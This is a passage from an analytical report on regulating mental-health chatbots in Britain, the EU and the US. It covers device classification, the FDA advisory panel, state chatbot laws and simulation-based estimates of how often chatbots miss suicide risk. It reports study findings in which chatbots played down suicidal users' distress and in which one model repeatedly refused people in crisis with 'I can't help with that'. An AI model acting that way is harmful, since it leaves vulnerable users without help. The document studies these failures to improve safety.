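In some of the MHRA's examples, adding a single safety feature moves a product from low to high functionality, which makes it a regulated device if it also has a medical purpose. A service in which a human coach reads and answers all users' text messages within 24 hours has low functionality, but one in which an algorithm assesses users' answers and gives the coach a list of users at high risk has high functionality. A peer support forum also moves from low to high functionality when the maker adds an algorithm that screens each post for risk before publishing it.

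A generative chatbot already has high functionality, so alerts to a clinician matter as evidence of its medical purpose. The MHRA counts risk assessment, triage and flagging as clinical tasks, so a maker that sends a clinic warnings about suicidal users can hardly describe its chatbot as being for everyday stress. Once the chatbot is a device, the alerts could also raise its class. In Great Britain, they might move it from Class I to Class IIa if clinicians treat them as decisive when choosing whom to help first.

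In the EU, a chatbot that alerts clinicians to suicide risk would probably be in Class IIb. *Reaching the last mile?* gives the example of an app that detects an abnormal heartbeat and contacts clinicians, and the same reasoning applies to suicide risk. A clinician may act on an alert or be reassured by its absence, so an error can leave a patient without help while their condition gets much worse. Because the patient could die, someone reading Rule 11 strictly could even argue for Class III.

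Moving from Class IIa to IIb means a wider review and outside audits for the maker. Any AI product in Class IIa or above also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which will add requirements on logging, accuracy and human oversight once its postponed rules for such systems apply. But a crisis number on the screen is fixed content and adds no functionality. A small company that wants to stay in a low class therefore has a reason to show the number and leave out the alert, even though Adam Raine's case suggests that referral alone can be a weak control.

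There is a good case for regulating chatbots with alerts more strictly. An alert that fails silently may be worse than no alert, because a clinic that relies on it may stop making its own checks. An independent reviewer should test how many people the alert misses, and the higher class requires an outside review. But a maker who leaves out the alert faces less scrutiny, although that product may be more dangerous.

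### Stated purpose or foreseeable use

People disagree about whether the law should depend on what a maker says its product is for or on how people will predictably use it. The best argument for stated purpose starts with certainty, because a company controls its own claims and needs to know before launch which law applies. *Reaching the last mile?* uses the example of a wooden stick, which is a food accessory when a company sells it for ice lollies and a medical device when a company sells it for examining throats. If use decided the matter, a lolly-stick maker could become a device manufacturer because some doctors used its sticks to examine throats.

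Evidence also depends on a defined purpose. A clinical trial needs a condition, a group of patients and an outcome, but a general-purpose chatbot isn't limited to particular ones. Nobody could validate ChatGPT for every health question a user might ask. The trade body techUK has warned against "over-classification" of AI as a medical device and against blurred boundaries with general-purpose AI. If makers responded to a wider law by blocking all discussion of mental health, they would remove something that most users in the Mental Health UK poll found beneficial.

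Supporters of a foreseeable-use test can reply that whether a chatbot harms someone doesn't depend on how its maker labels it. ISO 14971 already reflects this by requiring device makers to consider foreseeable misuse. But makers have to follow the standard only if their product qualifies as a device, so a company that expects people in crisis to use its chatbot can avoid analysing that risk by declaring the product non-medical.

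The comparison with the wooden stick also does not hold for language models. A stick sold for lollies stays the same whoever uses it, but a general-purpose chatbot can help someone with homework and later respond to their suicidal thoughts, as ChatGPT did with Adam Raine. The MHRA workshop report notes that a manufacturer's intent does not always determine what a language model produces. Delegates thought simple disclaimers were not enough when a model gives definite medical conclusions, and wanted its status as a device to depend on what it actually does and the risks it poses.

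They also suggested, less convincingly, that "You may have this disease" would not be medical advice but "You have this disease" would. Makers could satisfy that test by adding the word "may". The test also fits poorly with existing MHRA guidance, under which an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when the user is a member of the public.

Delegates also recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, because patients who find a regulated tool too restrictive can ask a general-purpose chatbot instead. But such a ban would be hard to apply to mental health, where a conversation about a break-up can turn into one about suicide within a few messages. If the chatbot stopped responding at that point, it could leave the user worse off.

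The case for classifying chatbots by their stated purpose is a strong argument against requiring full device certification for every general-purpose chatbot, but a much weaker one against imposing any duty at all. Device law ties hazard analysis to clinical evidence and, in the higher classes, outside approval, but a legislature could require hazard analysis alone. A company with hundreds of millions of users can list the foreseeable ways its chatbot might hurt someone, and test for them, without having to prove that it treats depression. The workshop's delegates spoke positively about extra oversight for products used in healthcare that are not devices, and some American states have passed laws aimed directly at chatbots.

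### The National Commission and the new Airlock

The MHRA launched a National Commission, chaired by a hospital doctor and a GP, in September 2025 to advise on these rules. It published the Commission's report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), on 10 September 2026. The report's central conclusion was that regulation should be more proportionate, cover a product's whole life and involve the whole health system.

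According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission found that makers themselves classify many AI products as Class I, which leaves regulators and others with a limited understanding of the risks and benefits to patients. It said some of these products may need more oversight than self-registration before anyone uses them. It wanted a new classification system that addresses the "known limitations" of Class I while remaining proportionate for low-risk products. These changes could subject therapy chatbots in Great Britain to outside review before launch for the first time.

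The Commission recommended updating the definition of a medical device to make it clearer when software falls under the law. That would help makers of wellbeing chatbots, who currently have to guess what purpose a regulator might infer from an advert. But a clearer definition could be wider or narrower than the present one. Unless the new wording covers foreseeable use, ChatGPT will probably stay outside the definition, and stricter Class I rules would then not apply to it.

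The Commission also proposed staged authorisation, in which a product would first go to healthcare providers that are ready to manage it, with extra risk controls, while the maker gathers evidence for full approval. This could ease the problem with alerts, because a maker could introduce them in a few clinics, where staff continue their own checks and record which patients the alerts miss, before other services depend on them. HTN reports that the Commission also recommended fines for manufacturers that break the rules.

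The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 and set out initial next steps for each (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Accepting them does not change the law. In its July guidance, the MHRA said the legal text for classifying software under the new UK framework was still being developed, so a chatbot launched before the reform falls under the existing rules.

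In the meantime, the MHRA is using regulatory sandboxes, in which companies and regulators work through difficult questions about real products. Its general scheme, the AI Airlock, opened applications on the day of the government response for a third phase focused on monitoring devices after release (Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026)). The AI in Mental Health Airlock followed on 23 November. The MHRA runs it with NICE, as part of a programme funded by the health charity Wellcome, to work out what evidence of safety and effectiveness is reasonable to expect from these products. People who have experienced mental health problems will take part alongside developers and clinicians.

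Applications close on 22 January 2027, so there are no results yet. Taking part does not exempt a company from device law, show that its product works or guarantee that the NHS will adopt it (Business Quarter, *MHRA opens mental health AI testing programme*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary, so it will tend to attract makers who already expect regulation. Numan brought its wellness coach to the earlier Airlock workshop, so borderline products can be included. Makers of general-purpose chatbots have less reason to apply, because they can keep offering their products in Britain without settling whether they are medical devices.

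## The FDA panel on AI therapists and state chatbot laws in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has not decided how makers of therapy chatbots should show that their products are safe. On 6 November 2025 it put the question to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, at a public online meeting. The meeting covered only products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. ChatGPT and Character.AI were therefore out of scope, although several members of the public discussed such products.

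By the time the panel met, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health, so its staff had to give the panel a hypothetical product to discuss.

FDA staff approached AI therapists much as a clinical safety officer would. Pamela Scott of the FDA said manufacturers should apply ISO 14971 throughout a product's life, and listed missed crises, misread symptoms and inadequate therapeutic content as possible hazards. US rules already require a hazard analysis, software validation and well-controlled trials for digital therapies without AI. If the FDA regulated a therapy chatbot in the same way, its maker would have to do a hazard analysis, which no rule required of Cass or OpenAI.

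### The products put to the panel

The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) describes a hypothetical patient with major depression who is often tearful and has repeatedly refused therapy, but is willing to try software. A clinician prescribes a chatbot that imitates a human therapist, for the patient to use alone at home. The manufacturer then wants to sell it without a prescription, let it diagnose depression by itself, extend it to several conditions "related to sadness", and offer it to people aged 21 and under. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that panel members seemed shocked by the questions and were at times speechless.

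The panel wanted more evidence at each step.

| Version | Main risks | Evidence | Human oversight | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription, adults with diagnosed depression | Missed signs of harm; unsafe or invented advice; overuse | Trials with a better comparison than a waiting list; daily functioning as well as symptoms; rate of missed safety events | A clinician assesses the patient first and agrees a plan in case symptoms worsen | Changes in performance, overuse, adverse events |
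| No prescription, diagnosed adults | People without the diagnosis use it; nobody notices decline | Results as good as supervised use; long-term safety data | A check on the diagnosis and a clear route to human help; mild cases only | Worsening symptoms and new harms |
| Diagnoses and treats depression alone | Misses another illness, severe depression or suicidal thoughts | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses; extensive randomised trials | The device stops or refers the user on when it is uncertain or risk is high | As above |
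| Diagnoses and treats several conditions | Diagnostic errors multiply; poorer patients get software while others get people | A very high bar, including validated physical or behavioural markers and long-term research | Strong systems for referring users to people | Intensive monitoring in real use |
| Prescription, aged 21 and under | Varying maturity; family conflict; excessive use | Large trials with child specialists | Continuous clinician oversight and strict limits on use | Adverse events, with data returned to clinicians |

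The panel considered the fourth version the riskiest of the adult products. Its user has been feeling sad but has no diagnosis and has not seen a clinician. That also fairly describes many people who talk to ChatGPT about their mood. This hypothetical product therefore closely resembles something people can already use for free, and which the FDA had excluded from the discussion.

### Controls, trials and updates

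The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists several risk controls for the prescription version. The clinician would look for physical causes of the symptoms, such as substance use or a metabolic condition, before prescribing. The app could have automatic reminders of its purpose and a single-tap button for reaching further support, including emergency services.

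The plan agreed in advance is probably the most useful of these, because it specifies what happens after an alert. The button works only if a person in crisis presses it. The patient in the FDA's scenario has refused therapy several times, so a plan that ends in a referral to a therapist may fail. The clinician would need to ask beforehand what help the patient would accept.

The panel requested the rate of missed safety events. This rate would fill a gap in the hazard log, where the rating is often based on a guess, but it is hard to measure in a trial. If a chatbot catches all of 100 crises, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 crises without a miss, and a trial with a few hundred patients is unlikely to include that many.

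Choosing a comparison group is also difficult. The FDA normally wants a sham treatment that matches the real one in everything except the therapeutic element. For a chatbot, the sham might be a version that chats pleasantly but offers no therapy. Pleasant chat may itself ease a person's loneliness or encourage their delusions, however. According to Law360, the FDA asked for advice on control groups and on keeping participants unaware of which treatment they had, but the discussion produced no firm answers.

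The speakers disagreed most about how to regulate products that keep changing. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the development of the therapy chatbot Therabot at Dartmouth, thought developers should test their own models continually while the FDA audits their methods. Two speakers from MIT wanted the FDA to require technical access so that independent researchers could run simulated crises on the live product. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen objected to waiting until after release, saying the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later.

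A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, setting out the updates it expects to make to a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer does not have to apply again for each change. For generative devices, the FDA said it would look at the limits on automatic updates, how the manufacturer tracks performance afterwards and how users learn about changes. Such a plan could suit routine improvements to a therapy chatbot, but it would not easily cover an upgrade as drastic as Tessa's.

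### How a chatbot stays outside FDA review

US law, like British law, starts from intended use, so the same dispute over stated purpose arises. The FDA infers a company's intent from its statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease from the definition of a device. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the rules for some software that meets the definition but seems low-risk, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" when their anxiety rises.

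Makers of support chatbots have the most to gain from the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a policy the agency revised on 6 January 2026. It covers low-risk products intended only for wellness. A claim to "manage stress" qualifies, but a claim that a product "helps treat an anxiety disorder" does not. A company could therefore sell a chatbot for managing stress without review, but would need authorisation to advertise the same software as a treatment for anxiety disorder.

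A product can name a condition and still qualify as a general wellness product. The FDA's example is software that records sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle. Few users are likely to notice the difference between such software and treatment, and someone with an anxiety disorder might reasonably choose either.

The FDA does not intend to check whether products covered by the policy are devices, or to enforce the requirements for review before sale, quality management or incident reporting for those products. It adds that being covered does not mean a product has been shown to be safe or effective.

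It is less clear that a generative chatbot counts as low-risk. The policy excludes products that are invasive or implanted, and technology, such as lasers, that could endanger people without specific controls. None of its nine worked examples is a chatbot. The FDA tells makers to consider whether it actively regulates products of the same type, and it does regulate computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders. A wellness chatbot that leads users through the same exercises is therefore harder to defend as low-risk than an app that plays relaxing music.

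The policy may also discourage crisis messages, which are a safety feature. Under a passage on wearable sensors, a product does not count as a general wellness product if it issues alerts recommending "specific clinical action". The FDA probably did not have crisis messages in mind, but a cautious lawyer might worry that the passage covers a chatbot that tells a suicidal user to go to an emergency department. The FDA could remove this doubt by adding a sentence that exempts crisis messages.

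At the November meeting, a psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness chatbot Ash, argued that existing FDA policy dealt with the main risks and that well-designed wellness products could remain low-risk. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the health research group NCHR, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Zuckerman's argument better fits the documented incidents, including Adam Raine's.

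### What the FDA has done since

The FDA's main response so far is a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices, released on 18 August 2026. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper rates risk on two scales. The first is what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A chatbot that explains depression would score lower on the first scale than one that tells a patient to change medication.

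The paper does not specify which products count as devices or how the two scales relate to the FDA's three risk classes. It asks whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards, which is close to what Abrams had warned against. For mental health chatbots, this trade would be reasonable only if the monitoring could detect harm quickly. That may be difficult because a user who dies or stops using the chatbot may be indistinguishable in the data from one who has lost interest.

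It also addresses chatbots built on another company's language model. The device manufacturer would remain responsible for evaluating the finished product, but the model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about the model. This could help a small company whose safety case depends on facts it cannot obtain, but the developer of a general-purpose model may have little reason to share them.

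None of this is binding. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, key guidance took years to appear, according to Covington. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on the new paper. At a conference in Boston that October, US and British regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. In early November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) still described the policy as one the FDA planned to develop.

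By September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices. A spokesperson for its parent department confirmed to the trade publication MedTech Dive that the agency had not authorised a generative AI device for any medical purpose. MedTech Dive also found that the FDA's list of planned documents included guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices.

Even so, the FDA has approved a way for one generative therapy product to reach patients without authorisation. Limbic, the London company whose referral chatbot the NHS uses, joined the FDA's TEMPO pilot in 2026. Its service, Unpacked, provides 20-minute cognitive behavioural therapy sessions by phone in an AI-generated voice. It is for people with clinically significant depression or anxiety who are on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA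 pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that clinicians review each patient's progress and session content, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over.

Under the pilot's terms, the FDA does not intend to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while manufacturers collect and report data from real use. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) says it has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices work for these uses. Limbic's chief executive says the company submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies. The arrangement follows the panel's advice to begin with clinician oversight, but it reverses the usual order, in which a company proves that a treatment works before offering it widely. Its safety depends heavily on how many patients each clinician supervises, particularly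 as Limbic presents the service as a way for clinicians to support far more people.

### Woebot and the cost of authorisation

The therapy chatbot app Woebot, which relied mainly on scripted replies, shut down on 30 June 2025. Its founder, the psychologist Alison Darcy, told the health news outlet STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation. She also said that AI was moving faster than the FDA, which had not worked out how to handle the large language models the company wanted to use.

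The FDA may not have been the whole explanation. Woebot had been available since 2017 without authorisation, so the requirements did not prevent the company from offering the original app. They were an obstacle to a different business, selling a treatment that doctors prescribe and insurers pay for. By 2025 Woebot also had to compete with free general-purpose chatbots.

FDA authorisation does not guarantee revenue. Pear Therapeutics had authorisation for apps treating addiction and insomnia, but went bankrupt in 2023 after struggling to get insurers to pay for them. At the November meeting, Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal research agency, said insurers were not yet covering fully standalone conversational tools. The head of Kintsugi, which was developing voice screening for depression, told the panel that start-ups faced long regulatory delays and uncertain payment.

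Darcy's account is still evidence that the cost of authorisation matters, especially to a small company with an uncertain market. But most of that cost probably comes from clinical trials and the years spent waiting for a decision. A hazard log and a programme of safety tests would cost much less, so Woebot's closure is a weak argument against requiring every company that offers emotional support to have them.

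### Three state laws

Illinois, Utah and California each passed a chatbot law in 2025. The table describes the laws as passed that year.

| | Illinois | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* | House Bill 452 | Senate Bill 243 |
| Covers | Anyone offering therapy, and licensed therapists who use AI | Suppliers of generative chatbots that people would reasonably believe provide therapy or help with a mental health condition | Operators of companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs |
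| Forbids | Therapy by AI alone; therapists letting AI make treatment decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations | Selling users' identifiable health information; targeting adverts using what they type | Operating without a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm |
| Requires | A licensed professional to deliver therapy and review any AI-generated treatment plan | Telling users that they are talking to AI | Crisis referrals; a published protocol; break reminders for known minors every three hours |
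| Enforcement | State fines of up to $10,000 per violation | State fines of up to $2,500 per violation | Lawsuits by injured users |
| Took effect | August 2025 | May 2025 | January 2026; annual reports from July 2027 |

Illinois has the strictest rule, but it relies on a licensed person to deliver the therapy and does not require anyone to analyse hazards. The law would stop a company from advertising an AI therapist, but it exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A general-purpose chatbot can therefore probably keep discussing depression in Illinois as long as its maker does not call this therapy. Much like device law, the ban depends on the product's stated purpose.

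Utah comes closest to requiring a safety case, but the document is optional. A supplier gains a legal defence against certain claims if it files a written policy with the state and follows it. The policy must identify reasonably foreseeable harmful interactions, provide for licensed therapists to take part in development, and explain how the supplier tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards. It must also describe how users can report harm and how the chatbot responds when someone is in immediate danger. A hazard log and a monitoring plan would contain most of this information.

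Under the law's standard for residual risk, testing should ensure that the chatbot's replies pose no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. This aim is sensible but hard to demonstrate, because nobody routinely counts how often human therapists miss a suicidal remark or make a patient worse. A supplier could also decide that the defence is not worth the work. Making the policy compulsory would create something close to the duty that was missing in the Tessa case.

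California's law, which followed publicity about the teenage deaths, covers the widest range of products because it applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, whether or not they make a medical claim. It clearly covers Character.AI. It probably also covers ChatGPT, because ChatGPT can hold a sustained, humanlike conversation, although OpenAI could argue that companionship is not its function.

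In California, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made in the previous year, and describe their protocols. These reports resemble post-market surveillance, but the number of referrals does not show whether they worked. By OpenAI's count, Adam Raine's conversations alone would have added more than 100 referrals to the total, even though those referrals failed. Regulators would learn more from a sample of conversations in which the chatbot should have made a referral and did not, or from a count of users who received several referrals in a month.

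### Federal power over the state laws

A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and directed officials to draft federal legislation that would override many of them. The legislation was to exempt child safety laws, which would protect at least part of California's law. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, so all three state laws remained in force. In September 2026, the head of UpDoc, a company that uses AI to follow up with patients, told MedTech Dive that without leadership from the FDA, companies still faced a patchwork of regulations.

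Federal device law could displace some state rules in future because it bars states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this restriction blocked many injury claims over devices with full premarket approval. At the November meeting, Abrams worried that companies might use FDA authorisation of an autonomous therapy chatbot to shield themselves from claims by users they had harmed. For now, general-purpose and wellness chatbots are subject to few federal device requirements that a state law could contradict.

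Limbic's phone service could test the boundary between federal and state rules. The FDA is letting an AI voice conduct therapy with Medicare patients under a clinician's supervision, but Illinois forbids licensed professionals from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients. If Limbic offers the service in Illinois, it will need a legal defence beyond the FDA's decision not to enforce its own rules.

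## Estimating the risk with simulated patients

The FDA's panel wanted to know how often a therapy chatbot misses a crisis, but a trial with a few hundred patients is too small to measure that. Researchers are trying to estimate the rate with simulated patients, like the simulated users in the research on delusions, because they can run thousands of conversations and repeat the test after every update. How useful the results are depends on how well the simulation covers the ways real people come to harm.

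### Two ways to list the hazards

A simulation can test only the hazards someone has thought of, so the first step is to list them. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) draws its list from 18 reported cases of harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. One case closely matches the Raine family's account. GPT-5 reduced each case to what the chatbot did and what happened to the user, then wrote 2,160 fictional versions in total, with users of different ages, sexes and incomes. It also wrote the users' messages, which grew more serious in stages taken from clinical models of each condition.

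Four language models answered these messages, and a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made harm more or less likely. It rated 51,693 replies as harmful, 37% of those it judged. The researchers then used software to group the harmful replies by similarity, which produced 15 patterns.

The largest pattern, found in 11,430 replies, was playing down the user's distress. In one scenario, the user had set up automatic payments for the utility bills, written down passwords and put the house deed in a folder for a niece. Google's Gemma 3 replied that this was practical and brave. This reply poses almost the same hazard as the remark about the dog in the earlier hazard log. In another pattern, 810 replies, nearly all from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, repeated "I can't help with that" to people in crisis. A test that looked only for dangerous content would have missed these replies.

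The count of 15 patterns is uncertain. GPT-5-mini named the patterns, and three of them have the same name. The list also depends on which models the researchers tested, since a role-play model called Euryale produced 40.6% of the harmful replies. On average, 86.7% of GPT-5's replies improved the situation, compared with 25.8% of Euryale's, so a company building on GPT-5 would need to repeat the exercise. The judge also read a description of how each story would end, which may have made some ordinary replies look worse.

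The other approach is to ask clinicians. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) followed seven trained peer counsellors for 18 months. They wrote instructions to make language models deliver cognitive behavioural therapy and tried the instructed models on themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists reviewed another 27 simulated sessions. This study also identified 15 risks, but most of them are different. One model kept labelling unrelated thoughts as "black-and-white thinking". Phrases such as "I understand" gave a false impression of a relationship, and replies could be insensitive to a client's culture.

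These failures would rarely make the news or lead to a court case. Someone who gets rigid, generic therapy from a chatbot may conclude that therapy doesn't work for them, and an incident list will miss that person because it mostly records harm dramatic enough to report. The clinicians' list may miss how chatbots respond to people who are manic or planning revenge, because peer counsellors who test a chatbot on themselves are unlikely to be in either state. The counsellors also used older models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and their contemporaries. Some of their 15 risks are breaches of professional ethics, and an analyst would have to work out what injury each could cause before adding it to a hazard log.

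A chatbot maker should probably start with the hazards clinicians identify and add incidents as they come to light, because a hazard only appears in an incident list after someone has been hurt. Safety engineering offers a third source of hazards, which *MATRIX* (2025) uses for chatbots that take medical histories.

### From missed signals to a probability

A list of hazards doesn't show how likely each one is. In November 2025 a preprint, *Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework for assessing the novel scope* of risk in healthcare language models, proposed a way to estimate P1 and P2 for a chatbot facing a possibly suicidal user. It tested 14 open models on three detection tasks: recognising suicidal thoughts, requests for therapy, and exchanges that had turned into something like therapy. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the test examples, and psychiatrists checked them.

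The result that matters for safety is the false-negative rate, the share of real signals that a model misses. The researchers used these rates to estimate P1, the probability that a hazard leads to a hazardous situation, and P2, the probability that a hazardous situation leads to harm. P1 ranged from 2.0×10⁻⁸ to 2.6×10⁻⁴, and P2 ranged from 7.1×10⁻⁵ to 9.6×10⁻³.

The lowest P1 almost certainly comes from multiplying larger probabilities, such as the chance that one check misses a signal and the chance that the next check misses it too. For example, if three checks each missed 1% of signals and their misses were unrelated, together they would miss one in a million. The lowest P1 can't have been measured directly, because showing that something happens no more than twice in 100 million times would take about 150 million examples without a failure.

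Multiplying the two upper values gives about 2.5×10⁻⁶, or one harm in 400,000 exposures. The table shows how many harms there would be in ten million exposures for each combination of values.

| | Lowest P2 | Highest P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest P1 | 0.000014 | 0.0019 |
| Highest P1 | 0.18 | 25 |

The figure of 25 may not describe any actual model. The preprint's abstract gives the ranges across all 14 models but doesn't specify whether the same model had the highest P1 and P2. If the highest values came from different models, every model's own figure would be below 25. The preprint reports notable exceptions to the pattern of larger models doing better, though a very small model might well be the worst on both.

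The abstract doesn't define an exposure either. The most natural reading is one interaction between the chatbot and a possibly suicidal user, as in the simulation. OpenAI has reported that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT, according to *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026). If each counted once a week, a service with that many such users would reach ten million exposures in just over eight weeks. But if the probability applies to each message, and a conversation contains 20 of the user's messages, ten million conversations at the upper values would produce about 500 harms instead of 25. A regulator would need to define an exposure before comparing two products.

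### What the estimates assume

P2 is the weaker half of the calculation because no software test can measure it, and analysts have to assume at least part of the link from an unsuitable reply to an injury. P2 also depends heavily on which harm is counted. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) gives US figures of about 2.2 million suicide attempts and 48,000 suicide deaths in 2024, or roughly 46 attempts per death. A P2 that counts attempts could therefore be dozens of times higher than one that counts only deaths, for the same chatbot and users.

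The test language is synthetic. Gemini wrote neutral messages well but made frequent errors in the examples that mattered most, those involving suicidal thoughts and therapy-like exchanges. Psychiatrists can correct or remove bad examples, but they can't easily notice ways of expressing despair that Gemini never produced, and a detector might miss messages that use them.

The models were also small, from 270 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial chatbots. They are more relevant to the filters around a chatbot. A filter has to read every message, so a maker may well choose a small, cheap model for it. Sword Health's safety system used a small model this way.

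Another option is to leave out probability. *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation* rates only the severity of the harm a bad answer could cause, on a five-point scale. This avoids false precision, but a maker with 50 severe hazards would have no way to decide which to fix first. The preprint's method seems more useful because the maker has to write down each guess, so a reviewer can challenge it. However, people may quote the final number without the guesses.

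### Two detectors that miss the same message

Combining detectors is an obvious way to lower P1, and the calculated benefit is large if their failures are independent. For example, if two detectors each miss 10% of suicidal messages and their misses are unrelated, 1% of suicidal messages, or 10 in 1,000, go undetected by both.

Now suppose that 900 of those messages are plain statements and 100 are indirect, like the remark about the dog. Each detector misses 2% of the plain ones and 82% of the indirect ones, which still adds up to 100 misses in 1,000. But the detectors now tend to miss the same messages, so adding the second one cuts the misses from 100 to about 68 instead of the expected 10.

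For two detectors that each miss a share *m* of messages, the general formula is:

P(both miss) = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' misses, from 0 if the misses are unrelated to 1 if the detectors always miss the same messages. In the example, ρ is about 0.64. The table shows how many suicidal messages out of 100,000 get past both detectors.

| Correlation | Each misses 10% | Each misses 1% |
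|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2,800 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 5,500 | 505 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The better the two detectors are, the more a given correlation between their misses multiplies the rate at which both miss. A correlation of 0.5 makes joint misses 5.5 times as common as they would be if the misses were unrelated when each detector misses 10%, and about 50 times as common when each misses 1%. A maker with two good detectors is therefore most likely to overestimate how well they work together. If the preprint's P1 values treat misses as unrelated, the true values could be much higher.

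Some evidence suggests that different models do badly on the same cases. In the simulations by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, all four models did relatively badly on a group of scenarios involving psychosis and homicide. GPT-5 did far better than the others overall, but its share of helpful replies fell from 97.7% in the best group of depression scenarios to 68.7% in the worst group of homicide scenarios. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a test by the company mpathic, in which six major models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than subtler cases. Both studies scored replies instead of detectors, so they can't be used to estimate ρ.

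A maker can easily measure the correlation by running both detectors on the same examples and counting the messages that both miss, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates. It can also add controls that don't depend on detection, such as the crisis button in the earlier hazard log.

### Scoring whole conversations

A chatbot that detects a crisis must also respond well to it. VERA-MH, an open-source test from the US mental health company Spring Health, scores whole conversations about suicide risk. A language model plays the user, the chatbot under test replies, and another model rates the transcript.

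The current version has 100 personas. Clinicians decided that 30% should be at high risk of suicide, 30% at medium risk, 30% at low risk and 10% at no risk. The personas also differ in age, isolation, recent troubles and how openly they disclose. Early simulated users wrote several neat paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the developers told the model playing them to write more like a real user and to leave if the chatbot stopped being useful. They recommend two conversations per persona, of up to 30 turns each.

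The judge works through up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, about five things:

- whether the chatbot noticed possible risk
- whether it asked directly about it
- whether it guided the user to human help
- whether it was supportive
- whether it kept within the limits of an AI

Within each area, the questions start with the most serious failures, and the judge stops at the first failure it finds. It then rates the chatbot as following best practice, as suboptimal with low potential for harm, or as having high potential for harm. Developers can see which question the chatbot failed, which helps them fix it more than a score alone would.

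*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) found that the first judge was more lenient than clinicians and matched their ratings only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the area. Results were much better in the later validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three rating each one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81.

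That is good evidence that a model can apply the scoring guide about as consistently as trained clinicians, but nobody has tested whether chatbots with better scores cause fewer deaths. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained on the guide. They gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism, and the study used an earlier version with only ten personas.

Belli and colleagues ran the 100-persona version on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. They report a separate result for each area instead of one overall score. This makes the models harder to rank, but it prevents a warm tone from making up for a missed crisis. In the first trials, in 2025, GPT-5 had the most best-practice ratings in all five areas. Claude Opus detected risk properly in 85.7% of its conversations, but in 34.3% it got only a middling rating for asking about risk. Those two figures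 may be unreliable because Claude Opus also simulated the user and rated the conversations.

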